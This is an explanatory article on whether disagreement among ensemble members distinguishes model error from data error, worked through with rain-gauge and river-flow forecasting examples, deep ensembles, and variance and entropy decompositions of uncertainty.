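# Whether ensemble disagreement separates model error from data error

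## What are ensembles, model error and data error?

An ensemble is a set of models, called members, that each make a prediction for the same case. Weather services, hydrologists and people who train neural networks build ensembles partly because the average of several predictions is often more accurate than any single one, and partly because the differences between the predictions seem informative. Most users trust an answer more when the members nearly agree on it, and suspect that the models handle the case badly when the answers scatter. This scatter is the members' disagreement, and its numerical measure, usually a variance or a standard deviation, is the spread.

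Disagreement among the models in an ensemble raises the suspicion that the models are wrong. But predictions also fail when the models are fine and the data are bad, and it's much less clear what disagreement means in that case.

Suppose a model predicts a river's flow from the rainfall recorded over its catchment, the land area that drains to one point on the river. Hydrologists often express both rainfall and flow in millimetres per day over the whole catchment so that they can compare the two directly. On the day of a storm, the rain gauge records 25 mm and the model predicts a flow of 10 mm, but the recorded flow is 20 mm. The difference between the predicted and recorded flow could have at least four causes.

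The error could come from the model. Perhaps weeks of earlier rain had soaked the ground, so most of the new rain ran off, and the model gave those weeks too little weight even though they were among its inputs. A better model would have predicted 20 mm from the same records, so the remedy is more training on similar storms or a different model design.

The rainfall record may also be wrong. A rain gauge is a funnel about as wide as a dinner plate, but its reading can be used to represent hundreds of square kilometres. The hydrologist Keith Beven notes in *Deep Learning, Epistemic Uncertainties and the Inexact Sciences* (2026) that in dry regions a limited number of gauges cannot represent the pattern of rainfall, even in experimental catchments. If 50 mm fell and the gauge caught only half of it, the model responded roughly correctly to a wrong input. Retraining won't fix that error, but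 a second gauge might.

The record can leave something out even when the gauge is right. Suppose 25 mm of warm rain falls on snow and the meltwater runs off with it. A model with no input for snow cannot account for the meltwater, and the remedy is a new measurement. *Facets of uncertainty* (Beven, 2016) describes a storm in January 2003 in which something like this may have happened. About 1.4 times as much water left the catchment as the gauges had recorded going in. No model that conserves water can reproduce that event, and Beven lists neglected snowmelt among the things to check.

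Last, the flow record may be wrong. Hydrologists usually measure the water level and convert it to flow with a rating curve, a fitted relation between the two. In a flood, they often have to extend the curve beyond the levels at which anyone has measured flow. Gallant and Wilson (2026), in *Ranked Right, Sized Wrong*, put the typical error at high flows within 10 to 20 percent, and higher when the curve is extrapolated. A doubling would therefore be extreme, but some of the missing 10 mm could easily come from errors in the record. The remedy for that part is to survey the river again and leave the model alone, since training it to match a bad record would make it worse.

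The first of these is model error, the part of a prediction's error that a better model could remove using the same inputs. The rest is data error, which remains even with the best model because inputs or recorded outcomes are wrong, incomplete or ambiguous. Data error in the inputs, such as the half-missed storm, is input error.

The line between model error and data error isn't always clear. A gauge that always catches half the rain does little harm, because a model trained on its records can learn to compensate. A gauge does more harm if it misses half the rain in some storms and none in others. Beven similarly argues that neural networks may exploit consistent errors but can't extract information from inconsistent ones.

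The size of the miss doesn't identify its cause either. If a model gives 10 mm where the record shows 20, a modeller can close the gap for that storm by changing the model's parameters or by scaling up the rainfall. Beven recalls a 2009 study in which Thyer and colleagues applied an adjustable multiplier to each storm's rainfall to improve the fit. The multipliers ranged from 0.5 to more than 3. Beven finds that range physically unrealistic and explains that the corrections reflected faults in the model as well as in the data.

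Beven grants that if the only aim is a good flood forecast tomorrow, how a model gets there is not really important. The distinction between model error and data error starts to matter when somebody can act on it, for example by collecting more training data or buying another gauge, and when conditions move outside the range of the training data. It also matters for science. Nearing and Gupta (2018), in *Ensembles vs. information theory*, argue that any test of a hypothesis about how a catchment works requires separating the two, because otherwise a good hypothesis can fail because of a bad gauge.

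### Error and uncertainty

An error is the difference between the recorded outcome and the prediction, so it exists only once the outcome is recorded. Uncertainty is an estimate, made beforehand, of how far off the prediction might be. Gallant and Wilson stress that at the time of a flood, the forecaster has the ensemble's spread but not the error.

For members that predict $f_1, \dots, f_M$ with mean $\bar f$, the usual spread is the variance

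$$s^2 = \frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(f_m - \bar f)^2,$$

or its square root, the standard deviation. Suppose five models predict 9, 10, 10, 10 and 11 mm for the storm above. Their mean is 10, the variance is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.7 mm. The record then shows 20 mm, so the error of the mean is 10 mm. The five models agree closely and all of them miss by at least 9.

The formula allows this because the recorded outcome $y$ doesn't appear in it. Any link between spread and error has to come from how the ensemble was built and what its members learned. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) complain that machine-learning papers often treat a model's own uncertainty as if it were a measure of its accuracy.

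### Four ways to build an ensemble

Much recent work on rivers uses the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, a neural network for sequences. It processes the weather one day at a time and carries a set of numbers, called its state, from each day to the next. At every step, learned "gates" control how much of the old state to keep, how much of the new day to add and how much to pass on to the output. This suits rivers because snow that falls in December can melt and reach the river in May. Gallant and Wilson's network takes in a year of daily precipitation and maximum and minimum temperatures, together with five fixed properties of the catchment (its area, mean elevation, elevation range, slope and glacier cover), and outputs a single day's flow. They trained it on records for 1980 to 2005 from 269 catchments in western Canada.

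The simplest way to turn one such network into an ensemble is to vary the **random start**. Training begins from random weights and runs through the data in a random order, so a second run produces a somewhat different network. Gallant and Wilson trained ten networks this way with the same design and data, which they describe as common practice in streamflow prediction. Outside hydrology, the survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) calls ensembles of independently trained networks the gold standard among the methods it compares.

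A second way, called bagging, is to vary the **training sample**. Each member trains on its own random draw from the records, so some storms appear twice in one member's data and never in another's. Members then tend to disagree where the prediction depends on a few storms.

Hydrologists more often vary the model's structure. One member might treat the soil as a bucket that overflows when full, while another might treat it as layers that water seeps through at different speeds. Nearing and Gupta count such ensembles as multi-model, along with ensembles that keep the same equations and change only the parameter values.

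The last option is to vary the **input**. The modeller runs one model on several versions of the storm, perhaps 25, 35 and 50 mm, to represent uncertainty in the gauge's reading. In Nearing and Gupta's more general scheme, the members can also differ in their measurement models, which are competing hypotheses about how the reading relates to the rain that fell.

Each of these ensembles produces a spread, but the spreads measure different things. In the random-start ensemble, all ten networks receive the same 25 mm of rainfall. In the input ensemble, the rainfall varies, but every run uses the same network, with whatever faults it has. Gallant and Wilson point out that an error common to all members cancels when you subtract one prediction from another, so the spread doesn't include it.

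### "Epistemic" and "aleatoric"

Most of the literature discusses these ideas in terms of *aleatoric* uncertainty, which relates to chance, and *epistemic* uncertainty, which relates to knowledge. Hydrologists often write "aleatory" instead of "aleatoric". Some writers use epistemic uncertainty to mean roughly uncertainty about model error, and aleatoric uncertainty to mean uncertainty about data error. Others use the terms differently, which affects how they classify the error from a faulty rain gauge.

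*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) is the usual reference in machine learning. It defines aleatoric uncertainty as the irreducible part. Even someone who knew the true relation between inputs and outcomes could give only probabilities, as with a coin toss. Epistemic uncertainty is lack of knowledge about the best model, either because the learner may have searched the wrong class of models or because it may have had too little data to find the best model within the class. In an example the paper borrows from weather forecasting, a forecaster can be very sure that the chance of rain is 50 percent, which is aleatoric uncertainty, or can put the chance at 20 percent based on little data, which is closer to epistemic uncertainty.

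However, "irreducible" means irreducible *with the given inputs*. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two classes of data points that overlap when plotted by one feature and separate cleanly when a second is added. Similarly, a model that has only rainfall data can't distinguish snowmelt from chance. With a year of temperatures added, a good model can estimate how much snow is lying, so what used to be noise becomes learnable, though learning it takes more training data. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating classifiers, also notes that measuring additional features can reduce aleatoric uncertainty in practice. Gillis and Trappenberg go further and call the split "a modeling convention".

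Nearing and Gupta start from experiments instead of learning algorithms. They use "epistemic uncertainty" for uncertainty about hypotheses, because the description of the catchment may be imperfect. Aleatory uncertainty comes from imprecise or incomplete data, since recorded rainfall would never fully determine recorded flow even with a perfect model. This is close to the machine-learning usage. But a rain gauge is also a physical system, so they require a full model to include a hypothesis about how it works. Doubt about that hypothesis is epistemic, while uncertainty about rain the gauge failed to register is aleatory because the information is missing.

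Beven instead reserves "aleatory" for variation with stable statistical properties, which averages out over a long record. Errors from sparse gauges or a rating curve extrapolated too far usually lack those properties. They vary from storm to storm and arise because too little is known about the actual rainfall or flow. He therefore classes them as epistemic uncertainty, along with ignorance about the catchment itself, and adds a further category, "disinformation", for records known to be inconsistent or wrong. One referee of his paper suggested that hydrology has only epistemic uncertainties.

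| Usage | Epistemic | Aleatoric / aleatory | A faulty rain gauge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning, after Hüllermeier and Waegeman | Ignorance about the best model | Chance that remains given the inputs | Aleatoric, if the same kind of fault runs through the training records |
| Nearing and Gupta | Imperfect hypotheses, including those about instruments | Imprecise or incomplete data | Aleatory for the rain it missed; epistemic for a wrong idea of how it works |
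| Beven | Lack of knowledge about the catchment or the data | Variation with stable statistics | Epistemic, unless its errors follow a stable statistical pattern |

The condition in the first row limits when that row applies. If the gauge worked throughout training and broke last week, the new readings no longer come from the process the model learned. Hüllermeier and Waegeman warn that such a change makes even assessing the uncertainty difficult, if not impossible.

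The hydrologists Nearing and Gupta reject the view, which they attribute to Beven, that probability suits aleatory uncertainty but not epistemic uncertainty. They see probability as fundamentally a calculus of knowledge. *Machine Learning* (2025), a review chapter for physicists, cautions that the two terms are not always used consistently and that machine-learning researchers usually mean the trained network when they say "the model". *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) recommends distinguishing the source of an uncertainty from its nature. In those terms, "the gauge" names a source, and whether anyone could reduce the uncertainty it causes is a separate question.

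Usage is also inconsistent within machine learning. Bickford Smith and colleagues find that one popular account uses "aleatoric" for four different quantities and "epistemic" for three. The four include the randomness in the process that generated the training data and the uncertainty that would remain in a model's predictions after unlimited data. These two can differ because the model may be wrong about the process.

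Definitions of epistemic uncertainty conflict on, among other things, whether it means disagreement between models. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, considers a learner that has narrowed the possibilities to two that contradict each other completely. In river forecasting, this would mean that one remaining model predicts a flood with certainty and the other rules it out. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum if it means disagreement, but close to zero if it depends on how many plausible models are left.

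### The question

Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe version space learning, an idealized setting in which the inputs fully determine the outcome, the training records contain no errors, and the true relation is among the candidate models. The learner keeps every candidate that fits all the records and drops the rest. The remaining candidates can disagree about a new case only because the records so far don't settle it, so more records would resolve the disagreement.

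Rivers don't meet those conditions. Rainfall records contain errors and don't determine flow, and Nearing and Gupta consider it effectively certain that no model in a hydrological ensemble is strictly correct. The question is how much of the inference still holds. Before the outcome is known, what does the members' disagreement about one case reveal about whether the coming error will be model error or data error? If an input is wrong or ambiguous, does that affect the disagreement, and could anyone distinguish that effect from the effect of a weakness in the models?

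Machine learning researchers commonly divide an ensemble's total uncertainty into a model part and a data part, and attribute disagreement between the ensemble's members to the model. Nearing and Gupta argue instead that a multi-model ensemble measures sensitivity to modelling choices, which need not track uncertainty at all. The rain gauge example gives some support to both views. There is no obvious reason for ten networks trained on ordinary storms to disagree about an ordinary reading of 25 mm, even if the reading is wrong. But if a jammed gauge reports 900 mm, which is unlike anything in the training data, the networks may well disagree because of a fault in the data.

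## How is an ensemble's uncertainty divided into a model part and a data part?

Gallant and Wilson trained ten streamflow networks that each output a single number, the day's flow. The spread of those ten numbers gives the model part of the uncertainty, but there is no data part, because the numbers can't be used to estimate how far the recorded flow is likely to fall from any one prediction. Estimating the data part requires each network to predict a probability distribution over the possible flows.

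### Deep ensembles

*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) proposed estimating uncertainty with ensembles of neural networks, which were already commonly used to improve accuracy. The leading alternative was the Bayesian neural network, which keeps a probability distribution over its weights and is often harder to implement and slower to train. A deep ensemble only requires training a fairly ordinary network several times.

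The members differ only in their random starts, as Gallant and Wilson's networks do. The recommended number of members is five. Every member trains on all the records because bagging, which gives each member only about 63 percent of the distinct records, made the results worse.

For a numerical outcome such as flow, each network outputs a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the following loss, summed over the recorded outcomes $y$:

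$$\frac{\log \sigma^2}{2} + \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

The second term grows with the size of the error but shrinks as the predicted variance grows. The first term rises with the variance, so the network can't minimize its loss by predicting a huge variance everywhere. If a network typically misses a certain kind of storm by 2 mm, its loss is lowest when it predicts a variance of 4 mm² for such storms. Nobody has to specify how noisy the rain gauges are, because the network learns the variance from its errors.

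Lakshminarayanan and colleagues compared learning variances with the cruder practice of training networks to output single numbers and using the spread of those numbers as the uncertainty. On a toy problem with 20 noisy points along a cubic curve, the learned variances gave better estimates of uncertainty. Combining several networks helped most at inputs far from the training points.

### Splitting the variance

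To combine the members, imagine picking one at random and then drawing a flow from its distribution. The variance of a flow drawn this way is

$$\sigma_*^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left(\sigma_m^2 + \mu_m^2\right) - \bar\mu^2,$$

where $\bar\mu$ is the average of the members' means. The average of the squared means, minus the square of their average, is just the variance of the means. So the formula rearranges to

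$$\underbrace{\sigma_*^2}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma_m^2}_{\text{data part}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(\mu_m - \bar\mu)^2}_{\text{model part}}.$$

Statisticians call this the law of total variance. *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2017) used it to divide the uncertainty of Bayesian neural networks.

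Suppose five members predict mean flows of 9, 10, 11, 12 and 13 mm for a storm, each with a variance of 4. The data part is the average variance, which is 4. The means differ from their average of 11 by −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and the squares of these differences add up to 10, so the model part is 10/5 = 2. The total is 6, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2.4 mm. (The usual spread formula divides by $M-1$ and would give 2.5 for the model part, but the two parts only add up exactly if you divide by $M$.)

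If this split is correct, enough extra training data would cut the variance from 6 to 4, and reducing it further would require better inputs or better flow records.

### Splitting the entropy

When the outcomes are categories, such as the object in a photograph, there is no obvious mean to take a variance around. Most researchers use Shannon entropy instead. For probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_K$ it is

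$$H(p) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log_2 p_k,$$

measured in bits. It equals 0 when one outcome is certain and 1 when there are two equally likely outcomes. If member $m$ predicts the probabilities $p^{(m)}$ and their average is $\bar p$, the split is

$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H\big(p^{(m)}\big)}_{\text{data part}} + \underbrace{I}_{\text{model part}}.$$

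The model part $I$ is the total uncertainty minus the members' average entropy. It is the mutual information between the outcome and the choice of member, which is the average amount by which learning which member is right would reduce your uncertainty about the outcome.

If two members both put the chance of a flood at 50 percent, the total uncertainty is 1 bit and each member's own entropy is also 1 bit, so the model part is 0. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give a similar example of a forecaster who is very sure that the chance of rain is 50 percent.

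Now suppose one member predicts a 90 percent chance of a flood and the other predicts 10 percent. Their average is still 50 percent, so the total is still 1 bit. But each member's entropy is only $-0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 0.47$ bit, which is the data part. The remaining 0.53 bit is the model part. Whether the river floods would now be strong evidence about which member is more accurate, while in the first case it would be no evidence.

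Depeweg and colleagues used the entropy split for active learning, in which a modeller chooses what data to collect next. Total uncertainty can be a poor guide because it is also high where outcomes are noisy and more data would do little to improve the model.

Whether to measure uncertainty by variance or entropy depends on the loss, which is the penalty for being wrong. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* derives both measures as the lowest loss you can expect given your beliefs. If the loss is the squared error, this is the variance of your beliefs. If you state probabilities and the loss is the negative logarithm of the one you gave to the actual outcome, it is the entropy of your beliefs. Two people who use different losses can therefore reasonably measure the same ensemble's uncertainty differently.

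### What the parts assume

Both formulas are identities, so the parts add up to the total whatever the members predict. This does not show that one part measures model uncertainty and the other measures data uncertainty.

The model part reflects uncertainty about the model only if the ensemble's members represent the plausible models in proportion to their plausibility. The Bayesian formulas average over every possible setting of the network's weights, but a deep ensemble uses only five or ten networks. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, call this a rather coarse approximation. They expect small ensembles to systematically miss less probable models, which mainly distorts the model part.

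The data part reflects the data only if each member predicts the right variance, and training doesn't guarantee this. A network learns the variance from its prediction errors, some of which come from flaws in the network itself. Suppose noise in the records produces a variance of 4, but a network has also failed to learn the effect of earlier rain. It predicts 3 mm too little for storms on wet ground and 3 mm too much for storms on dry ground. If the two kinds of storm are equally common, its squared errors average 4 + 9 = 13, so it learns to predict a variance of 13. A better model could remove 9 of that using the same inputs, so the 9 is model error, but the data part includes all 13. If all five members have the same weakness, their means agree and the model part is close to zero.

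The loss function can make this worse. Gillis and Trappenberg note that it gives too little weight to the cases the network fits badly. Each record's pull on the predicted mean is its error divided by the predicted variance, so a miss of 4 mm has a pull of 4 if the predicted variance is 1, but only 0.25 if it is 16. Once a network predicts a high variance for some kind of storm, those storms do little to improve its predictions. Researchers have proposed modified losses that correct for this.

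### Is disagreement the same as ignorance?

Wimmer and colleagues object to the entropy split for reasons that would apply even if the ensemble members represented the learner's beliefs perfectly. If a river has no records, for example, a learner might consider every flood probability from 0 to 1 equally plausible. It's hard to know less than that, so you'd expect the model part to be at its largest. But of the total of 1 bit, the model part is only 0.28 bit and the data part is 0.72 bit.

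The model part reaches its maximum of 1 bit in a different case, where the learner is sure that the river either always floods or never does and considers the two equally likely. That learner knows much more about the river. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict between models and is a poor measure of ignorance.

They also object that the data part depends on what the learner doesn't know. With no records, the true data uncertainty could be anywhere from 0 to 1 bit. The 0.72 figure averages over these possibilities, and it will change as records come in even if the river stays the same. Wimmer and colleagues trained image classifiers on between 1 and 100 percent of the available images, and in three of four cases the data part fell as the training set grew.

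Wimmer and colleagues therefore question whether the model and data parts should be added to give the total. Before any data arrive, ideal measures of total uncertainty and model uncertainty should both be at their maximum. If the two measures share a scale, subtracting the model part from the total leaves a data part of zero, even for an outcome as random as a coin toss. They suggest that this subtraction gives, at best, a lower bound on the true data uncertainty.

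Bickford Smith and colleagues interpret the two parts more charitably, as estimates of how much uncertainty more data would and wouldn't remove. For the river with no records, enough records would remove the whole bit of uncertainty if it in fact always floods, but none if its true flood probability is 50 percent. The 0.28 bit is the average reduction across all the flood probabilities that the learner treats as plausible. It's a reasonable guess, but it can be far off for a particular river. In their simulations, such guesses were poor when data were scarce, even though the models were simple and certain to converge on the truth eventually.

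Yet in their active-learning comparisons, choosing data by mutual information produced better models than choosing it by total entropy. They suggest this is because mutual information is a better measure of how much the next observation will reveal about a model's parameters than of how much uncertainty unlimited data would remove. If that's right, the split is more reliable for deciding what to measure next than for estimating how much of a forecast's uncertainty comes from the model.

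### Alternatives to mutual information

Four of the five authors of the Wimmer critique later worked on a replacement. Sale, Hofman and colleagues (2024), in *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, treat each category as a separate yes-or-no question. If member $m$ gives a category the probability $\theta_m$, and the members' average is $\bar\theta$, then

$$\underbrace{\bar\theta(1-\bar\theta)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\theta_m(1-\theta_m)}_{\text{data part}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(\theta_m-\bar\theta)^2}_{\text{model part}}.$$

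Adding these up over the categories gives figures for the whole prediction. The table compares these figures with the entropy split for pairs of members that predict "flood" or "no flood".

| Flood probabilities from two members | Entropy split in bits (total = data + model) | Label-wise variance split (total = data + model) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 1.00 = 1.00 + 0.00 | 0.50 = 0.50 + 0.00 |
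| 90% and 10% | 1.00 = 0.47 + 0.53 | 0.50 = 0.18 + 0.32 |
| 60% and 40% | 1.00 = 0.97 + 0.03 | 0.50 = 0.48 + 0.02 |
| 95% and 75% | 0.61 = 0.55 + 0.06 | 0.26 = 0.24 + 0.02 |

In the last two rows, the members are 20 percentage points apart. Mutual information doubles when both probabilities move towards certainty, while the variance stays the same. Wimmer and colleagues had argued that a measure of ignorance should depend only on how spread out the beliefs are, and the label-wise measure satisfies this. In the second row, the model part makes up 53 percent of the total by one measure and 64 percent by the other, so how much of the uncertainty "comes from the model" depends partly on the measure.

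The complaint about ignorance also applies to the replacement. For the river with no records, its model part is one third of the total. Like mutual information, the model part is largest for the learner who is sure that the river either always floods or never does. Sale and colleagues' proof that complete ignorance gives the highest possible value covers only the total. In *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026) adopt the label-wise split for language models and write that it avoids the violations they list for mutual information. They claim too much, because their list includes the failure to give complete ignorance the highest model part.

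Sale and colleagues also defend adding the parts. They define the data part as the loss you would expect if you knew the true probability, and the model part as the extra loss from not knowing it, so the two must add up to the total. But the data part is an average over the learner's beliefs, so it shifts as those beliefs change. In their tests with ensembles of five networks, the entropy and variance measures performed about equally well at identifying predictions to reject and images from unfamiliar datasets.

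Gillis and Trappenberg describe another family of measures, which compare each member with every other member instead of with the ensemble's average. The average is a questionable benchmark when the ensemble is small. One of these measures averages the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, over all pairs. It is more sensitive to disagreement than mutual information, but it can grow without limit when a member gives some outcome almost no chance. If the members at 90 and 10 percent move to 99.9 and 0.1 percent, mutual information rises from 0.53 to 0.99 bits, while the divergence between them rises from 2.5 to 9.9 bits. A bounded version avoids this problem but is somewhat less sensitive.

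### Why random starts might be enough

None of these measures explains why a deep ensemble's disagreement should reflect a lack of data when its members all train on the same records. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, look for an answer in frequentist statistics, where uncertainty means how much a result would change with a new sample of data.

They first show what mutual information amounts to when there is a lot of data. For an outcome with two possibilities and true probability $p$, it is approximately

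$$I \approx \frac{v}{2p(1-p)},$$

where $v$ is the variance that the predicted probability would have across repeated draws of the training data. (This gives natural units; dividing by $\ln 2$ converts them to bits.) The variance $v$ shrinks in proportion to the number of records. The denominator explains the doubling in the table, because the same variance counts for more when the outcome is nearly certain. Wimmer and colleagues consider this a defect, but Jain and Bates find it intuitive. If the predictions vary while the true outcome is nearly certain, there is a lot left to learn. They don't claim that mutual information is the best measure, however.

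They then estimate mutual information without any Bayesian calculation. They give the training records random weights and refit the model, repeat this many times, and apply the entropy split to the refitted models. They prove that the estimate becomes accurate as the data grow. With neural networks, the refitted models differ both because the records' weights change and because training starts from a random point, and the estimate can be divided into a component for each. *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Learning* had already divided variance in a similar way in 2021.

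Jain and Bates measured the component from reweighting the records and the component from random starts on 120,000 news articles, 900 skin-lesion images and two collections of everyday images. The reweighting component was only about 20% to 55% as large as the random-start component. The model part of an ordinary deep ensemble's uncertainty was 83% to 94% as large as the random-start component and ranked the test cases in much the same order. Jain and Bates conclude that deep ensembles work because they capture the larger component.

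The proof behind this explanation covers only the smaller component. It assumes that exactly one setting of the model's parameters describes the data correctly, which Jain and Bates admit is doubtful for deep networks. It also assumes that training always finds the best fit. Under those conditions, the random start would make no difference, and a deep ensemble would have no spread. The only evidence for the larger component comes from the experiments, which show that random starts cause a lot of disagreement but not that the disagreement reflects missing data.

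The distinction affects what to do about a large model part. Jain and Bates suggest that training more members may reduce uncertainty more than collecting more data would. A hydrologist who responds to disagreement by gathering more storm records could be reducing the smaller component of the uncertainty.

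## Does disagreement rise when an input is wrong?

When an input is wrong, an ensemble's disagreement may rise, fall or barely change, depending on how differently the members respond to that input. The size of the resulting error matters much less, because all the members usually share most of it, and the shared part cancels when you compare them.

### A shared error cancels out

Suppose $x$ mm of rain falls but the record shows $x+e$, and every member receives the same record. If $e$ is small enough to treat each model as a straight line near $x$, member $m$ predicts

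$$f_m(x+e) \approx f_m(x) + g_m e,$$

where the slope $g_m$ is the extra flow the member predicts for each extra millimetre of rain. The average prediction therefore moves by $\bar g e$, where $\bar g$ is the average slope. Subtracting the average from each prediction leaves

$$f_m(x+e) - \bar f(x+e) \approx \big[f_m(x) - \bar f(x)\big] + (g_m - \bar g)\,e.$$

The shared shift $\bar g e$ has dropped out. The input error now appears only alongside $g_m - \bar g$, the difference between one member's slope and the average. Squaring and averaging over the members gives the new variance:

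$$s^2(x+e) \approx s^2(x) + 2e\,\mathrm{Cov}(f_m, g_m) + e^2\,\mathrm{Var}(g_m).$$

The last term is never negative, but the middle one can be, so a wrong input can reduce disagreement.

Suppose 40 mm of rain falls and half of it reaches the river. Three ensemble members predict the flow by multiplying the recorded rainfall by 0.48, 0.50 and 0.52. From a correct record, they predict 19.2, 20 and 20.8 mm, with a standard deviation of 0.65 mm (dividing by $M$, as in the variance split). If the gauge catches only half the rain and records 20 mm, they predict 9.6, 10 and 10.4 mm. The mean prediction is then 10 mm too low, but the standard deviation halves to 0.33 mm. A forecaster who used the standard deviation as an error bar would become more confident, even though the error is about 30 times as large as the bar.

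If the gauge had recorded 80 mm instead, the standard deviation would have doubled to 1.3 mm. But it would also be 1.3 mm for a real storm of 80 mm. The members receive only the record, so their predictions are the same whether the record is right or wrong. This is true of any ensemble, with or without the straight-line approximation. Disagreement can show that the members handle a certain kind of reading differently, but not directly that the reading is false.

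Gallant and Wilson pointed out this cancellation for errors shared by their ten networks. They took their rainfall data from ERA5-Land, a gridded reconstruction of past weather, and they list systematic errors in such data among the errors that the spread does not reflect.

### Familiar noise, impossible readings and plausible mistakes

Ensemble members can partly correct for an input fault if their training data contained similar faults. Suppose storm rainfall over a catchment is normally distributed with a mean of 40 mm and a standard deviation of 10 mm, and exactly half the rain reaches the river. The gauge adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 5 mm.

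The recorded rainfall then has a variance of 100 + 25 = 125, of which 80 percent reflects real differences between storms. A reading 10 mm above average therefore indicates a storm that is typically only 8 mm above average. The best model for predicting flow from the recorded rainfall $w$ has a slope of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, rather than the true 0.5, and predicts $4 + 0.4w$. Statisticians call this flattening attenuation. The variance that remains in the flow $y$ is

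$$\mathrm{Var}(y \mid w) = 0.5^2 \times \frac{10^2 \times 5^2}{10^2 + 5^2} = 5.$$

With enough records, every well-trained member learns the same line and predicts a variance of 5. The members agree, so the model part is zero and the data part is 5, as intended. Training on more storms would not reduce the variance, but halving the gauge's noise and retraining the members would cut it to about 1.5.

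However, the variance of 5 describes the readings as a group. A member assigns the same variance to an exact reading and to one that is 10 mm off. If gauges are noisier in snow and the inputs show when it is snowing, members can learn a larger variance for snowy days. A forecaster can then trust those readings less, but still can't tell which ones are wrong.

Better data can create model error here. If someone installs a perfect gauge but keeps the old models, the models will predict that 28 mm of a 60 mm storm will reach the river, when the correct amount is 30 mm. They all apply the same correction for noise that no longer exists, so they still agree.

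Networks can also learn to correct for consistent faults in real weather data. Kratzert, Klotz and colleagues (2021), in *A note on leveraging synergy in multiple meteorological data sets*, trained LSTMs on weather records from three sources, Daymet, Maurer and NLDAS, for 531 US catchments. In 325 of the catchments, Maurer's daily rainfall matched Daymet's better after a shift of one day. Such datasets can differ in when a calendar day begins. Networks given all three sources learned to largely ignore Maurer's rainfall for the current day and used its values for earlier days instead.

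The jammed gauge's reading of 900 mm, by contrast, may make the members disagree. If no storm in training exceeded 120 mm, the training records do little to constrain the members' predictions at 900 mm, and their different random starts may lead to very different answers. Disagreement is then a useful warning, but it doesn't distinguish a broken gauge from a record-breaking storm, since both lie outside the training range. A simple limit on acceptable readings would have caught this faulty reading without an ensemble.

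The members may also agree when an input is wrong. Kratzert and colleagues note, when explaining their sensitivity measure, that the functions inside an LSTM's gates are almost flat at both extremes. Once a huge rainfall value pushes the gates into a flat region, increasing it further hardly changes the output. The slopes $g_m$ are then close to zero, and members that level off at similar flows will agree even if the input is absurd.

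The gauge that records 20 mm when 40 mm fell is harder to catch than either familiar noise or an impossible reading. Plenty of real storms drop 20 mm, so the reading is well within the training range. The members trained on the noisy gauge all predict 4 + 0.4 × 20 = 12 mm, with a variance of 5. The river delivers 20 mm, so the error is 8 mm, more than three and a half predicted standard deviations. But the model part is zero and the data part is the same as on any other day, so neither can be used to detect the fault.

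Faults of this kind can make an unusual storm look ordinary. If 150 mm falls and the gauge records 60 mm, the ensemble members receive a familiar input, which removes the warning that their disagreement over the correct value might have given.

The ensemble's uncertainty can still reflect a plausible mistake if the wrong value conflicts with another input. A reading of 20 mm may be normal by itself but strange when a second gauge reads 45 mm. If the members receive both readings, the pair may lie outside their training range even though each reading is inside it. Or, if such conflicts were common in training, members that predict a variance can learn to predict a larger one whenever the gauges conflict.

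### Varying the input instead of the model

A modeller can make disagreement reflect doubt about the rainfall by running the model on several versions of the rainfall data, called an input ensemble. These versions may be existing datasets or random draws around the recorded value. If the draws have variance $v$ and the model has slope $g$ with respect to rainfall, the predictions have a variance of about $g^2v$.

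This variance depends on what the modeller assumes about the gauge. If she allows for errors of about 10 percent and the gauge missed half the storm, the spread will be too small. She also has to avoid counting the same noise twice. The members trained on the noisy gauge already predict a variance of 5 to allow for its errors. If she adds random noise with a standard deviation of 5 mm to their input, the variation in their means will add 0.4² × 25 = 4, for a total variance of 9 instead of the correct 5. Adding noise to the inputs makes more sense for a model that predicts flow from true rainfall, but the draws should then represent the rain that probably fell, given the reading. For a reading of 20 mm, these draws would centre on 24 mm with a variance of 20, and multiplying that variance by 0.5² gives 5.

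Ideally the modeller varies both the input and the model, and runs every model on every version of the input. This is a crossed design. Suppose two models and two rainfall records give the following flows in millimetres:

| | Model A | Model B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainfall record 1 | 10 | 12 | 11 |
| Rainfall record 2 | 18 | 22 | 20 |
| Average | 14 | 17 | 15.5 |

The four predictions have a variance of 22.75, which is the sum of three parts. The averages for the two records, 11 and 20, are each 4.5 from the overall average, so the input accounts for 4.5² = 20.25. The averages for the two models, 14 and 17, are each 1.5 from it, so the model accounts for 1.5² = 2.25. The third part is the remaining 0.25.

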